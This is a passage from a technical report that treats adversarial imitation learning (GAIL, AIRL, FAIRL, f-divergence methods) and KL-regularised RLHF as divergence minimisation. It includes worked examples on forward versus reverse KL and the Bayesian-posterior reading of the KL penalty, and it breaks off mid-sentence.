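# Adversarial imitation and KL-regularised reinforcement learning as divergence minimisation

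## Policies, occupancy measures and the two directions of KL

Adversarial imitation learning and KL-regularised reinforcement learning are two ways of training a policy, a rule by which a machine chooses its actions. Adversarial imitation starts from recordings of an expert. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and training changes the learner until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. KL-regularised reinforcement learning starts from an existing model and a reward, a number that scores behaviour. Training raises the reward but penalises the learner for moving away from the existing model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers commonly use KL-regularised reinforcement learning to fine-tune chatbots on human feedback.

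Both methods amount to minimising a divergence between two distributions. They differ in which distributions they compare, the order of those distributions in the divergence, and what the learner would match if training fully succeeded. These differences are easy to miss in the notation, so the definitions need care.

### Decision processes and occupancy

The common setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and one complete run of states and actions is a trajectory. Leaving aside any randomness in the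 rewards, its probability is a product, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out step by step:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Training changes only the π factors. The environment supplies the rest.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high expected return. Averaging over whole trajectories is awkward, because their number grows exponentially with their length. The occupancy measure offers a way round. For runs of T steps it is

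ρ(s, a) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give the intuition: run the policy infinitely often and count how frequently each state-action pair turns up. For processes without a fixed end, *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) uses a discounted version, (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), in which a discount factor γ below 1 gives later visits less weight. Either way the occupancies sum to one.

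Expected return is then just an average of reward under the occupancy measure, multiplied by the length of the run. The proof only changes the order of two sums:

E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σₜ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a) = T · Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ(s, a) r(s, a).

If a policy turns left at a junction on an average of three steps in an episode of T = 10, and only those steps earn a reward, of 1 each, the expected return is 10 × 0.3 = 3. In the discounted case, 1/(1 − γ) replaces T. Some papers, including *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), leave the occupancies unnormalised, so they don't need this factor.

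The factor T is the same for every policy only if all episodes have the same length, which Ghasemipour and colleagues assume. When lengths vary, a standard fix is to keep each finished episode in an absorbing state until step T. This state leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

A policy determines its occupancy measure, and the occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the policy visits, since dividing ρ(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s gives π(a | s). Two policies with the same occupancy measure also earn the same expected return under every reward that depends on state and action. Similar occupancy measures give similar returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two returns differ by at most T times the total variation distance between the occupancies, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. An imitator that matches an expert's occupancy measure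 can therefore do as well as the expert without anyone knowing what the expert was trying to achieve, and Murphy gives this as the reason for imitating by divergence minimisation.

Expected return is also linear in the occupancy measure. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of possible occupancies in a finite process as a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A linear function on such a solid always has a maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy always maximises expected return. Adding a divergence term makes the objective nonlinear, and the best policy can then be random.

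### Text generation as a decision process

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding decision process, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness in a response comes from the policy. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of partly written responses, uses this set-up in a typical form, with no discounting and a reward only when the response ends.

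*CPGD* (2025), which proposes a more stable training method for language models, describes both this token-level process and a response-level one. In the response-level process, the state is the prompt, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. Both processes give a response the same total reward. They also give it the same probability, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

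Each state in text generation also has exactly one history, because text only grows, whereas a robot can reach the same position by many routes. The next state may no longer be certain once a model calls tools or waits for a user's reply, because part of that state then comes from outside the model. Murphy treats this case separately, with transitions that may be unknown and random.

### Behaviour cloning and RLHF

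The simplest way to imitate an expert is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning and does not require running the learner during training. Pre-training a language model on text is an example. When the learner acts on its own, however, its small errors lead to states that the expert never visited, where it has no recorded examples to guide it and makes further errors. Adversarial imitation instead compares the states and actions that the learner produces with the expert's.

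*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic RLHF pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which is behaviour cloning. They then collect human preferences between pairs of responses and fit a reward model r to them. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

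The last step is where the KL penalty enters. In Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the objective to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over the learner's own responses, π₀ is the reference policy (normally the model as it stood before this step) and β sets the price of departing from it. The penalty can also go inside the reward, as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). This is an odd sort of reward, since it changes whenever the policy does.

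Developers now combine RLHF with training on verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, and they can use the same KL penalty in both.

### f-divergences and the direction of KL

KL is one member of a family. Write p for the target distribution and q for the learner's. Following Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 (and a mild continuity condition) and define

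D_f(p ‖ q) = Σₓ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)).

When p and q are identical, the ratio p/q is 1 everywhere, so their f-divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative because f is convex, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The choice of f determines how much weight the divergence gives to over- and under-representation.

| Divergence | f(u), with u = p/q | Written out |
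|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | Σ p log(p/q) |
| Reverse KL | −log u | Σ q log(q/p) |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2)] | ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | Σ (p − q)²/q |

In this report, forward KL is KL(target ‖ learner), an average over the target's samples, and reverse KL is KL(learner ‖ target), an average over the learner's own samples. The literature has no single convention for these names. Ghasemipour and colleagues put the expert first when they derive reverse KL from −log u, but they put the learner first when they tabulate the objectives of different methods, and in that order u log u yields reverse KL. Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, also call forward KL the M-projection and reverse KL the I-projection. Work on language models often compares the learner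 with the reference policy π₀ instead of a target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for example, uses "forward" for KL(π₀ ‖ π) and "reverse" for KL(π ‖ π₀). The penalty in J(π) is a reverse KL in that sense, but π₀ is only where training starts, and the reward pulls the learner towards a different distribution.

Behaviour cloning maximises the probability of the expert's recorded actions. This is the same as minimising the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, averaged over the states the expert visits.

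The two directions also require different information. Forward KL requires samples from the target, which in imitation are the expert's demonstrations. Reverse KL requires only samples from the learner and a way to score them against the target. RLHF has a reward model to score responses but no stock of ideal responses to copy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on keeping a model's reasoning diverse, gives the difficulty of sampling from the target as the obstacle to using forward KL there. The choice of direction therefore often depends as much on what data exist as on which errors are considered worse.

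### A worked example

Ke and colleagues imagine an expert who steers round a tree, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Let the target distribution put probability 0.49 on left, 0.02 on straight into the tree and 0.49 on right. Suppose only two learners are available. Learner A gives these actions probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so it nearly always goes left. Learner M gives each action probability 1/3, so it hits the tree one time in three.

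With natural logarithms, forward KL is about 0.32 for M and 0.80 for A, and reverse KL is about 0.68 for M and 0.48 for A. M is therefore the better imitator under forward KL, and A is better under reverse KL.

Forward KL weights its terms by the target's probabilities, here the expert's. The expert goes right 49% of the time and A hardly ever does, which adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.05), or about 1.12, to A's total. A's surplus on the left subtracts only about 0.30. M's visits to the tree barely count because the expert's weight there is 0.02. Reverse KL weights its terms by the learner's own probabilities. M's visits to the tree now add ⅓ × log(0.333/0.02), or about 0.94, while A's neglect of the right-hand route adds nothing because A rarely goes there. Forward KL is infinite if the learner never does something the expert sometimes does, and reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case, when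 the learner sometimes does something the expert never does.

Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering, because it favours a learner that spreads over all the target's peaks, even if that means filling the gap between them. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking, because it favours a learner that settles on some of the peaks. The choice of peak is arbitrary here, since a learner that nearly always went right would score exactly the same as A. Jensen–Shannon is symmetric, but in this case it is lower for M than for A (0.10 against 0.14), as forward KL is. Chi-squared is also lower for M, by a much wider margin (0.44 against 4.08).

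Which direction is better depends on the task. M would be disastrous for a driver. If the three outcomes were instead three styles of poem, A would lose most of the expert's range, while M would produce the rare style too often, which would do little harm.

The disagreement also depends on A and M being the only candidates. Both divergences are zero when the learner equals the target and positive otherwise, so minimising either one recovers the target if it is realisable, meaning that some available policy matches it exactly. The two directions can give different best learners only when the target is not realisable, and even then they may give the same one. For example, a third candidate with probabilities (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) would have the lowest divergence in both directions, with a forward KL of about 0.05 and a reverse KL of about 0.08.

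In a less contrived case, Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of several, which no single Gaussian can match. The best fit had mean 1.01 and standard deviation 1.83 under forward KL, and mean 1.58 and standard deviation 1.63 under reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon fell in between, and chi-squared gave the widest fit of the four. Switching from forward to reverse KL moved the mean considerably but reduced the standard deviation by only about a tenth. The strength of reverse KL's "mode-seeking" tendency depends on the target and the available policies, and it does not always produce a collapse as complete as A's.

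### Three views

Researchers interpret this mathematics in three ways. The first treats imitation as occupancy matching, so adversarial training succeeds to the extent that it brings the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, and the methods differ mainly in the divergence they use. The second treats the KL penalty as part of Bayesian inference, where the reference policy is a prior belief about good text, the reward is evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. The third treats the KL penalty as a constraint on reward maximisation. The reward model only approximates what people want, and the penalty limits how far training can exploit its errors.

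The last two interpretations concern the same formula, J(π), so we cannot choose between them by algebra, but they lead to different expectations. If the posterior is the goal, a learner that reaches it has succeeded, however varied its answers. If the penalty is a restraint, success depends on whether a given amount of KL actually keeps a flawed reward from doing damage.

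## Adversarial imitation as matching an expert's occupancy measure

The view of imitation as occupancy matching came out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which aims to infer the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour. An imitator can then be trained on the inferred reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that, apart from a bonus for randomness, this two-stage process produces the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's. Someone who only wants the policy therefore doesn't need to infer the reward first.

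### From inferred rewards to matched occupancies

Ho and Ermon work with a cost c(s, a), which is a reward with its sign reversed. Many costs can explain the same behaviour (under a constant cost, every policy is optimal), so they use a version of IRL that favours random policies. It includes the causal entropy H(π), the average of −log π(a | s) over the states and actions the policy visits. The IRL stage looks for a cost under which the expert does better than any other policy, by as wide a margin as possible:

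max over c of { min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_expert[c] − ψ(c) }.

Here ψ is a regulariser, a convex penalty that constrains the cost function. The second stage finds the policy that minimises E_π[c] − H(π), where c is the cost from the first stage.

Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the two expectations combine into Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c, where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_π the learner's. The whole expression is convex in ρ_π and concave in c, which allows us to swap the minimum and the maximum. Maximising over the cost first leaves

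min over π of ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π), where ψ\*(x) = max over c of { Σ x c − ψ(c) }.

The cost function has disappeared. What remains is a measure of the mismatch between two occupancy measures, and ψ determines which measure it is.

With a constant ψ, any mismatch lets the cost grow without limit, so the learner must match the expert exactly. This is a drawback because a finite set of recordings contains only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly could never visit the rest. Older methods instead allowed only costs built from a few hand-picked features. These methods scale well, but the learner only has to match the expert on those features.

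Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any negative cost and charges −c − log(1 − eᶜ) for it, averaged over the expert's data. Substituting this into ψ\* leaves E_π[c] + E_expert[log(1 − eᶜ)] to maximise. Now write eᶜ as 1 − D, where D lies between 0 and 1:

ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of { E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)] }.

This is the objective of an ordinary classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability, which has caused some confusion about their reward.) Its maximum is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant. The resulting method is called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), after the generative adversarial networks that train image generators against a classifier in the same way.

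Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. On the harder locomotion tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. The feature-based methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

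In these experiments, Ho and Ermon set the entropy term's weight to zero on every task except the reaching one, so the results support occupancy matching more than maximum entropy.

### A bound that samples can estimate

Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that a suitable ψ yields any f-divergence, not just Jensen–Shannon. They turned this into a general algorithm, f-MAX, and Ke and colleagues independently developed another, f-VIM. An f-divergence is difficult to compute here because it depends on the ratio u = ρ_E/ρ_π, and we have only samples from each occupancy measure.

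The solution uses the convex conjugate of f, defined as f\*(t) = max over u of { tu − f(u) }. For a convex function the operation undoes itself, so f(u) = max over t of { tu − f\*(t) }. Put this into the definition of the divergence:

D_f(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) = Σ ρ_π · max over t of { t ρ_E/ρ_π − f\*(t) }.

The best t may differ from one state-action pair to the next. If we replace it with the output of some function T(s, a), the result can only get smaller:

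D_f(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) ≥ E_expert[T] − E_π[f\*(T)].

Both terms on the right are averages over samples. The two sides are equal when T = f′(u), so we can estimate the divergence by training a network T to maximise the right-hand side. We can then train the policy to reduce this estimate.

However, the inequality gives only a lower bound, so a poorly trained T underestimates the divergence, and the policy minimises this underestimate. A low value may mean that the learner has matched the expert, or only that T does not distinguish between them.

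### The training loop and its rewards

In practice, most methods train an ordinary classifier whichever divergence they have in mind. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these from the expert's. With equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), and its logit, log D − log(1 − D), is h = log u, the log ratio of expert to learner density.
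3. Convert the logit into a reward for each state-action pair the learner visited.
4. Improve the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, holding the discriminator fixed, and return to step 1.

The choice of divergence enters only at step 3. To find the right reward, consider how the divergence changes when the policy does. It is a sum of terms ρ_π f(ρ_E/ρ_π), and the derivative of one such term with respect to ρ_π is f(u) − u f′(u). Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward r changes ρ_π so as to increase Σ ρ_π r. The policy update therefore follows the divergence downhill if

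r = u f′(u) − f(u).

In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann write the same reward as f\*(f′(u)), which follows from the variational bound when T is optimal.

For reverse KL, f(u) = −log u and the reward is h − 1. When all episodes have the same length, the constant has no effect, so the reward is effectively the logit h. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses this reward, so Ghasemipour and colleagues identify AIRL as minimising reverse KL. For Jensen–Shannon, the formula gives ½ log((1 + u)/2), which is −log(1 − D) after dropping a constant and a factor of one half. For forward KL, it gives u, or eʰ.

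The derivative of u f′(u) − f(u) is u f″(u), which is never negative for a convex f, so the reward for an f-divergence never falls as h rises. Conversely, given any smooth reward that rises with h, we can integrate twice to find a convex f that produces it. We can therefore test whether an f-divergence produces a given reward, including several in the literature that people chose for other reasons.

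One of these is log D, which Ghasemipour and colleagues give as GAIL's reward. It rises with h, so it does follow an f-divergence. That divergence is 2 KL(m ‖ ρ_E), where m is the even mixture of expert and learner, rather than Jensen–Shannon. Another is −h·eʰ, the reward of their FAIRL method, designed to minimise forward KL. It rises only until h = −1 and then falls ever more steeply, so it fails the test.

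| Reward | Divergence whose gradient it follows | h = −2 | h = 0 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (AIRL) | Reverse KL | −2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| −log(1 − D) (GAIL) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| eʰ | Forward KL | 0.14 | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| log D | 2 KL(m ‖ ρ_E) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| −h·eʰ (FAIRL) | None | 0.27 | 0 | −14.78 |

At h = 2, the expert visits a state-action pair about seven times as often as the learner does. Every other reward in the table is highest there, whereas FAIRL's is a large penalty.

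### Forward KL in value and in gradient

Ghasemipour and colleagues gave FAIRL's reward its odd shape because they concluded that the natural reward for forward KL, u, provides no training signal. Its average under the learner's own distribution is exactly 1 whatever the learner does, because Σ ρ_π · ρ_E/ρ_π = Σ ρ_E = 1. The average of FAIRL's reward, −h·eʰ, is exactly minus the forward KL.

A task with one step and two actions shows what goes wrong. Suppose the expert chooses each action half the time, and the learner chooses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The ratios u are then 0.83 and 1.25, and their average under the learner's policy is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1. But the policy update holds these ratios fixed as rewards, so the learner can raise its average reward by choosing the second action more often, which moves it towards the expert. The average returns to 1 only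 once the discriminator has adjusted to the new policy.

FAIRL's rewards in the same situation are 0.15 for the first action and −0.28 for the second. Their average is −0.02 and the forward KL is 0.02, which agrees with the derivation. But a learner that follows these rewards will choose the first action even more, although it already chooses it too often. The same problem occurs whenever the learner is close to a perfect match. There, eʰ is approximately 1 + h and −h·eʰ is approximately −h, so the FAIRL reward pushes the learner in the opposite direction to the true gradient.

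FAIRL nevertheless trained good policies in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, once they had tuned it separately from AIRL. Gradient descent on forward KL doesn't explain that success, so comparing FAIRL with AIRL is a doubtful way to compare the two directions of KL.

### Matching without an expert

If imitation is distribution matching, the target distribution need not come from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this by writing short scripts that generate points in space. They then used a reverse-KL version of their method to train policies to match the distribution of those points. The policies received no reward function or demonstrations. One simulated arm learned to trace a wave around an imaginary cylinder, and another learned, rather crudely, to push an object towards a goal. These results are good evidence that policies can learn from distribution matching alone.

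However, the learner may be unable to match a hand-drawn target, and if the target has separate peaks, the learner may never find some of them. An expert's occupancy measure avoids the first problem when the learner can represent the expert's policy and acts in the same environment.

### What the optimal discriminator leaves out

Everything so far assumes that the discriminator's logit equals h. In practice the logit is only an estimate, and rewards that are harmless in theory can become unmanageable. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) found this in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* when they ran f-VIM on four simulated robots. With the usual output functions for forward and reverse KL, training broke down in every environment because the policy gradients exploded. Ghasemipour and colleagues had avoided this by clipping the logits to between −10 and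 10. Even with clipping, eʰ can reach about 22,000, and FAIRL's reward can fall to about −220,000.

To address this, Arumugam and colleagues made the reward a sigmoid of the discriminator's output, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and adjusted the discriminator's objective to compensate. With 20 demonstrations, all four divergences they tried then produced policies close to the expert's. They said their success with forward KL contradicted Ghasemipour and colleagues' claim that the method cannot work with that divergence, and suggested that it worked because their discriminator was not optimal. But the two-action example shows that an optimal discriminator would not have prevented it from working.

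Their fix also changes the objective to a different f-divergence. The correct reward for forward KL is u, but a sigmoid cannot exceed 1. With a fully trained discriminator, the reward would be the smaller of u and 1, so actions the learner takes slightly less often than the expert would get the same reward as actions it hardly ever takes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for bounded rewards than for forward KL.

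The discriminator also needs some overlap between the two sets of samples. If the learner never goes where the expert goes, a powerful classifier can separate the samples perfectly, and its logits then grow without indicating which way the learner should move. Arenz and Neumann encountered this with a method that learns from recordings alone and trains its density-ratio estimate for many steps in each round. With their settings, the method failed to learn when it started from a random policy, but worked when it started from a behaviour-cloned policy, which already visited roughly the right states.

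Scarce expert data causes a similar problem. A flexible enough discriminator could memorise the demonstrations and reject everything else, including good behaviour that the expert happened not to show. The optimal discriminator on a finite sample is therefore undesirable. Practitioners avoid reaching it by using gradient penalties, small networks and few updates. These choices affect which differences the learner must correct, so the divergence alone cannot explain the result.

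### A reward that expires

The reward is also specific to the policy that produced the samples. In the two-action example, AIRL's rewards are −0.18 and 0.22. If these rewards are held fixed, the policy that maximises them always takes the second action, which puts it much further from the expert than the original 60–40 split. A newly trained discriminator would then give the first action the higher reward, and the learner could swing back and forth indefinitely. This is why GAIL takes small policy steps, using Ho and Ermon's update rule, which limits the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.

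Arenz and Neumann set out to remove this restriction for reverse KL. Let π̃ be the policy on which the discriminator trained, and h̃ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π̃) the resulting reward. For any new policy π,

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_π̃) − E_π[h̃].

The first term on the right is hard to compute, but it is never larger than the KL between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. Replacing it with this trajectory KL gives an upper bound on the divergence, which is exact when π = π̃. Any policy that lowers the bound therefore lowers the divergence, however large the step. In the two-action example, the best policy under the bound is proportional to π̃ · exp(h̃), which is the expert's 50–50 split, so the learner matches the expert in one update.

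Arenz and Neumann's objective has the form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with the previous policy as the reference. They also show that AIRL already contains the KL penalty, because its logit is a learned reward minus log π(a | s), and the second term changes with the policy. They conclude that AIRL is not really an adversarial method and does not need small updates.

The conclusion doesn't hold for tasks with many steps. A trajectory KL is a sum over steps, but Arenz and Neumann average it over time, as they do the reward, to get a step-by-step objective. AIRL gives the two terms the same relative weight, which makes the penalty too weak. Suppose the first action of a 100-step episode takes the learner into one of two rooms, where it stays and has no more decisions to make. The expert picks each room half the time, and the learner picks the first 60% of the time. The reward in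 the second room is now 0.22 on each of the 100 steps, but the KL penalty applies only once. The best policy under this objective almost always picks the second room, and the reverse KL to the expert rises from 0.02 to about 0.69. Weighting the penalty 100 times as heavily restores the bound and the 50–50 split.

Large updates can still work in practice. On a simulated running robot, Arenz and Neumann's recordings-only method made 10,000 policy updates per round, while the adversarial method they compared it with made one. Their method generally performed better across the four robots they used. They warn that neither method was regularised and that the comparison was not meant to show a practical advantage.

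### Searching for a reward directly

If the theory leaves out so much of what happens in training, one could also choose the reward by experiment. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose reward functions by combining existing ones, starting with those of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, and log D. They trained a policy with each candidate on a small version of the game Space Invaders. The candidates that survived were those whose policies ended closest to the expert's demonstrations in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's mass must move to form the other. The search tried 200 candidates in three hours. The winner was

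r(h) = ½ σ(h) (tanh(h) + 1),

where σ is the logistic function. Compared with GAIL, the best of the starting rewards, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% in the game used for the search. It also did better than all the existing rewards on two other small games. On a set of simulated robots its average score was the highest, although AIRL had a slightly better median.

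The new reward is 0.002 at h = −2, 0.25 at h = 0 and 0.86 at h = 2. Chirra and colleagues found that most of the learner's log ratios during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with near-random behaviour. GAIL gives such behaviour 18% of its reward for a perfect match, compared with less than 1% under the new reward. They suggest this smaller share makes the signal less noisy. Two simpler S-shaped rewards, which fall off less sharply, performed worse.

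Their reward rises with h everywhere, so by the test above it corresponds to a valid f-divergence, although they state that it doesn't and that it therefore lacks theoretical guarantees. It has the same guarantee as GAIL's reward, under the same unrealistic conditions. The search found a better divergence for these tasks, or at least one that works better with imperfect discriminators.

Two further results limit how much of a method's performance can be attributed to its divergence. AIRL's reward and log D both did badly on the small games, where episodes vary in length. Both rewards are mostly negative there, and Chirra and colleagues think the learner therefore learned to end the game early. Adding a constant to either reward would leave its divergence unchanged but could remove the incentive to end early.

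They also compared GAIL and the new reward with four different discriminator regularisers and with none. The new reward scored higher in three of these five settings and GAIL in two. GAIL's score, averaged over three games on a scale where the expert scores 1, ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 across the settings, although it was nominally minimising the same Jensen–Shannon divergence in all of them. In most settings, the gap between the two rewards was much smaller than that range.

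## The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

An adversarial imitator has recordings of the behaviour it should match. KL-regularised reinforcement learning has only a reward and a reference policy, but together these also define a distribution for the learner to match. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret that distribution as a Bayesian posterior in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The distribution's existence follows from algebra, but this interpretation of it suits some rewards much better than others.

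### The target distribution

Start by writing the objective as a single average over the learner's responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Now take out a factor of −β and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of its exponential:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

This would be a KL divergence if the terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) summed to one. They sum to some other number, Z. Dividing them by Z gives a proper distribution, π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and the objective becomes

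J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z doesn't depend on the learner, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the learner to π\*. This divergence is different from the penalty, which measures the distance to π₀. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the equivalence, assuming only that β is positive and the reward has an upper bound. The equivalence also holds within any restricted set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent. Each prompt has its own Z and target, and training averages over prompts.

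Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with the following probabilities and rewards.

| Response | π₀ | Reward | π₀ · exp(r) | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. At β = 1, Z is 2.15, so the highest possible value of J is log Z, or 0.77. The reference policy has J = 0.50, and the difference of 0.27 is its reverse KL to the target. A policy that always gives the third response has J = −0.30, which is lower than the untrained reference policy's.

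For real text, Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Comparing J for two policies therefore shows which is closer to the target, but not how close either is.

### Prior, likelihood and evidence

The Bayesian reading comes from a general framework called control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews. It turns the reward into an imaginary observation. Let O be a variable that equals 1 if a response is "optimal", and define

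p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards cannot be positive. This is easy to arrange, because subtracting the highest reward from all of them leaves π\* unchanged. In the example the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities at β = 1 are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | O = 1) = π₀(y) p(O = 1 | y) / p(O = 1).

Here π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the left-hand side is the posterior, which equals π\*. The denominator is the evidence, the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy is optimal.

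We can sample from the posterior exactly by drawing responses from π₀ and keeping each one with probability p(O = 1 | y). In the example, this keeps 29% of responses at β = 1 and 15% at β = 0.5. When texts are long and rewards vary widely, it may keep so few that the method is impractical.

Variational inference avoids the wait by training a policy to approximate the posterior. For any policy π, Jensen's inequality gives

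log p(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) · π₀(y) p(O = 1 | y)/π(y) ≥ E[r(y)]/β − KL(π ‖ π₀).

The right-hand side, known as the evidence lower bound, is J(π)/β computed with the shifted rewards. It is less than the log evidence by exactly KL(π ‖ π\*), and since the log evidence is fixed, raising the bound brings the policy closer to the posterior. On this account, the KL penalty follows from treating the original model as a prior, rather than being an extra safeguard added to reinforcement learning.

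### The argument from collapse

Korbak, Perez and Buckley prefer this account because, without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward gives only the best-scoring response, or a mixture of those that tie for best. In the example, it would give the third response every time. They cite translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation as tasks where researchers have seen reward maximisation make a model's output less fluent and less varied.

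They stress that better exploration or a better reward would not solve this. Even if the learner could try every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still produce only the text with the highest reward. That is clearly wrong for a request such as "write me a story". They acknowledge that one might want only the best output for a translation or a summary, but reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. The second reply does not answer the objection, because the most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward.

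"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also compares training methods. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning produces a degenerate distribution. Generative distributional control, which is not reinforcement learning and minimises a forward KL to a chosen target, works about as well as KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that KL-regularised reinforcement learning succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

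This comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone who regards the penalty as a restraint on reward maximisation also expects trouble without it, so the half about removing the penalty favours neither view. The other half shows that training can reach a good policy without reinforcement learning, but the reward still matters in the usual recipe, because without it the target would be π₀. Some developers have also dropped the penalty when training models on long chains of reasoning, as Dymetman notes. Their models often lose variety, but they become more accurate.

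### Choosing a target and reaching it

The more useful part of the paper separates two tasks, which it calls modelling and inference. Modelling is deciding which distribution the model should ideally have, and inference is finding a way to sample from it, at least approximately. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target distribution or from a poor approximation to a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

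A constraint, rather than an exponentiated reward, can also define the target. If a chatbot must never swear but may otherwise behave as before, the target can be π₀ restricted to texts without swearwords. These texts keep their relative probabilities, so matching the target does not require the chatbot to lose fluency or variety.

Several methods that look unrelated also turn out to approximate the same kind of target. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Rejection sampling leaves the weights alone and filters the responses. Guided decoding adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes. The target itself supplies the exact rule for guided decoding:

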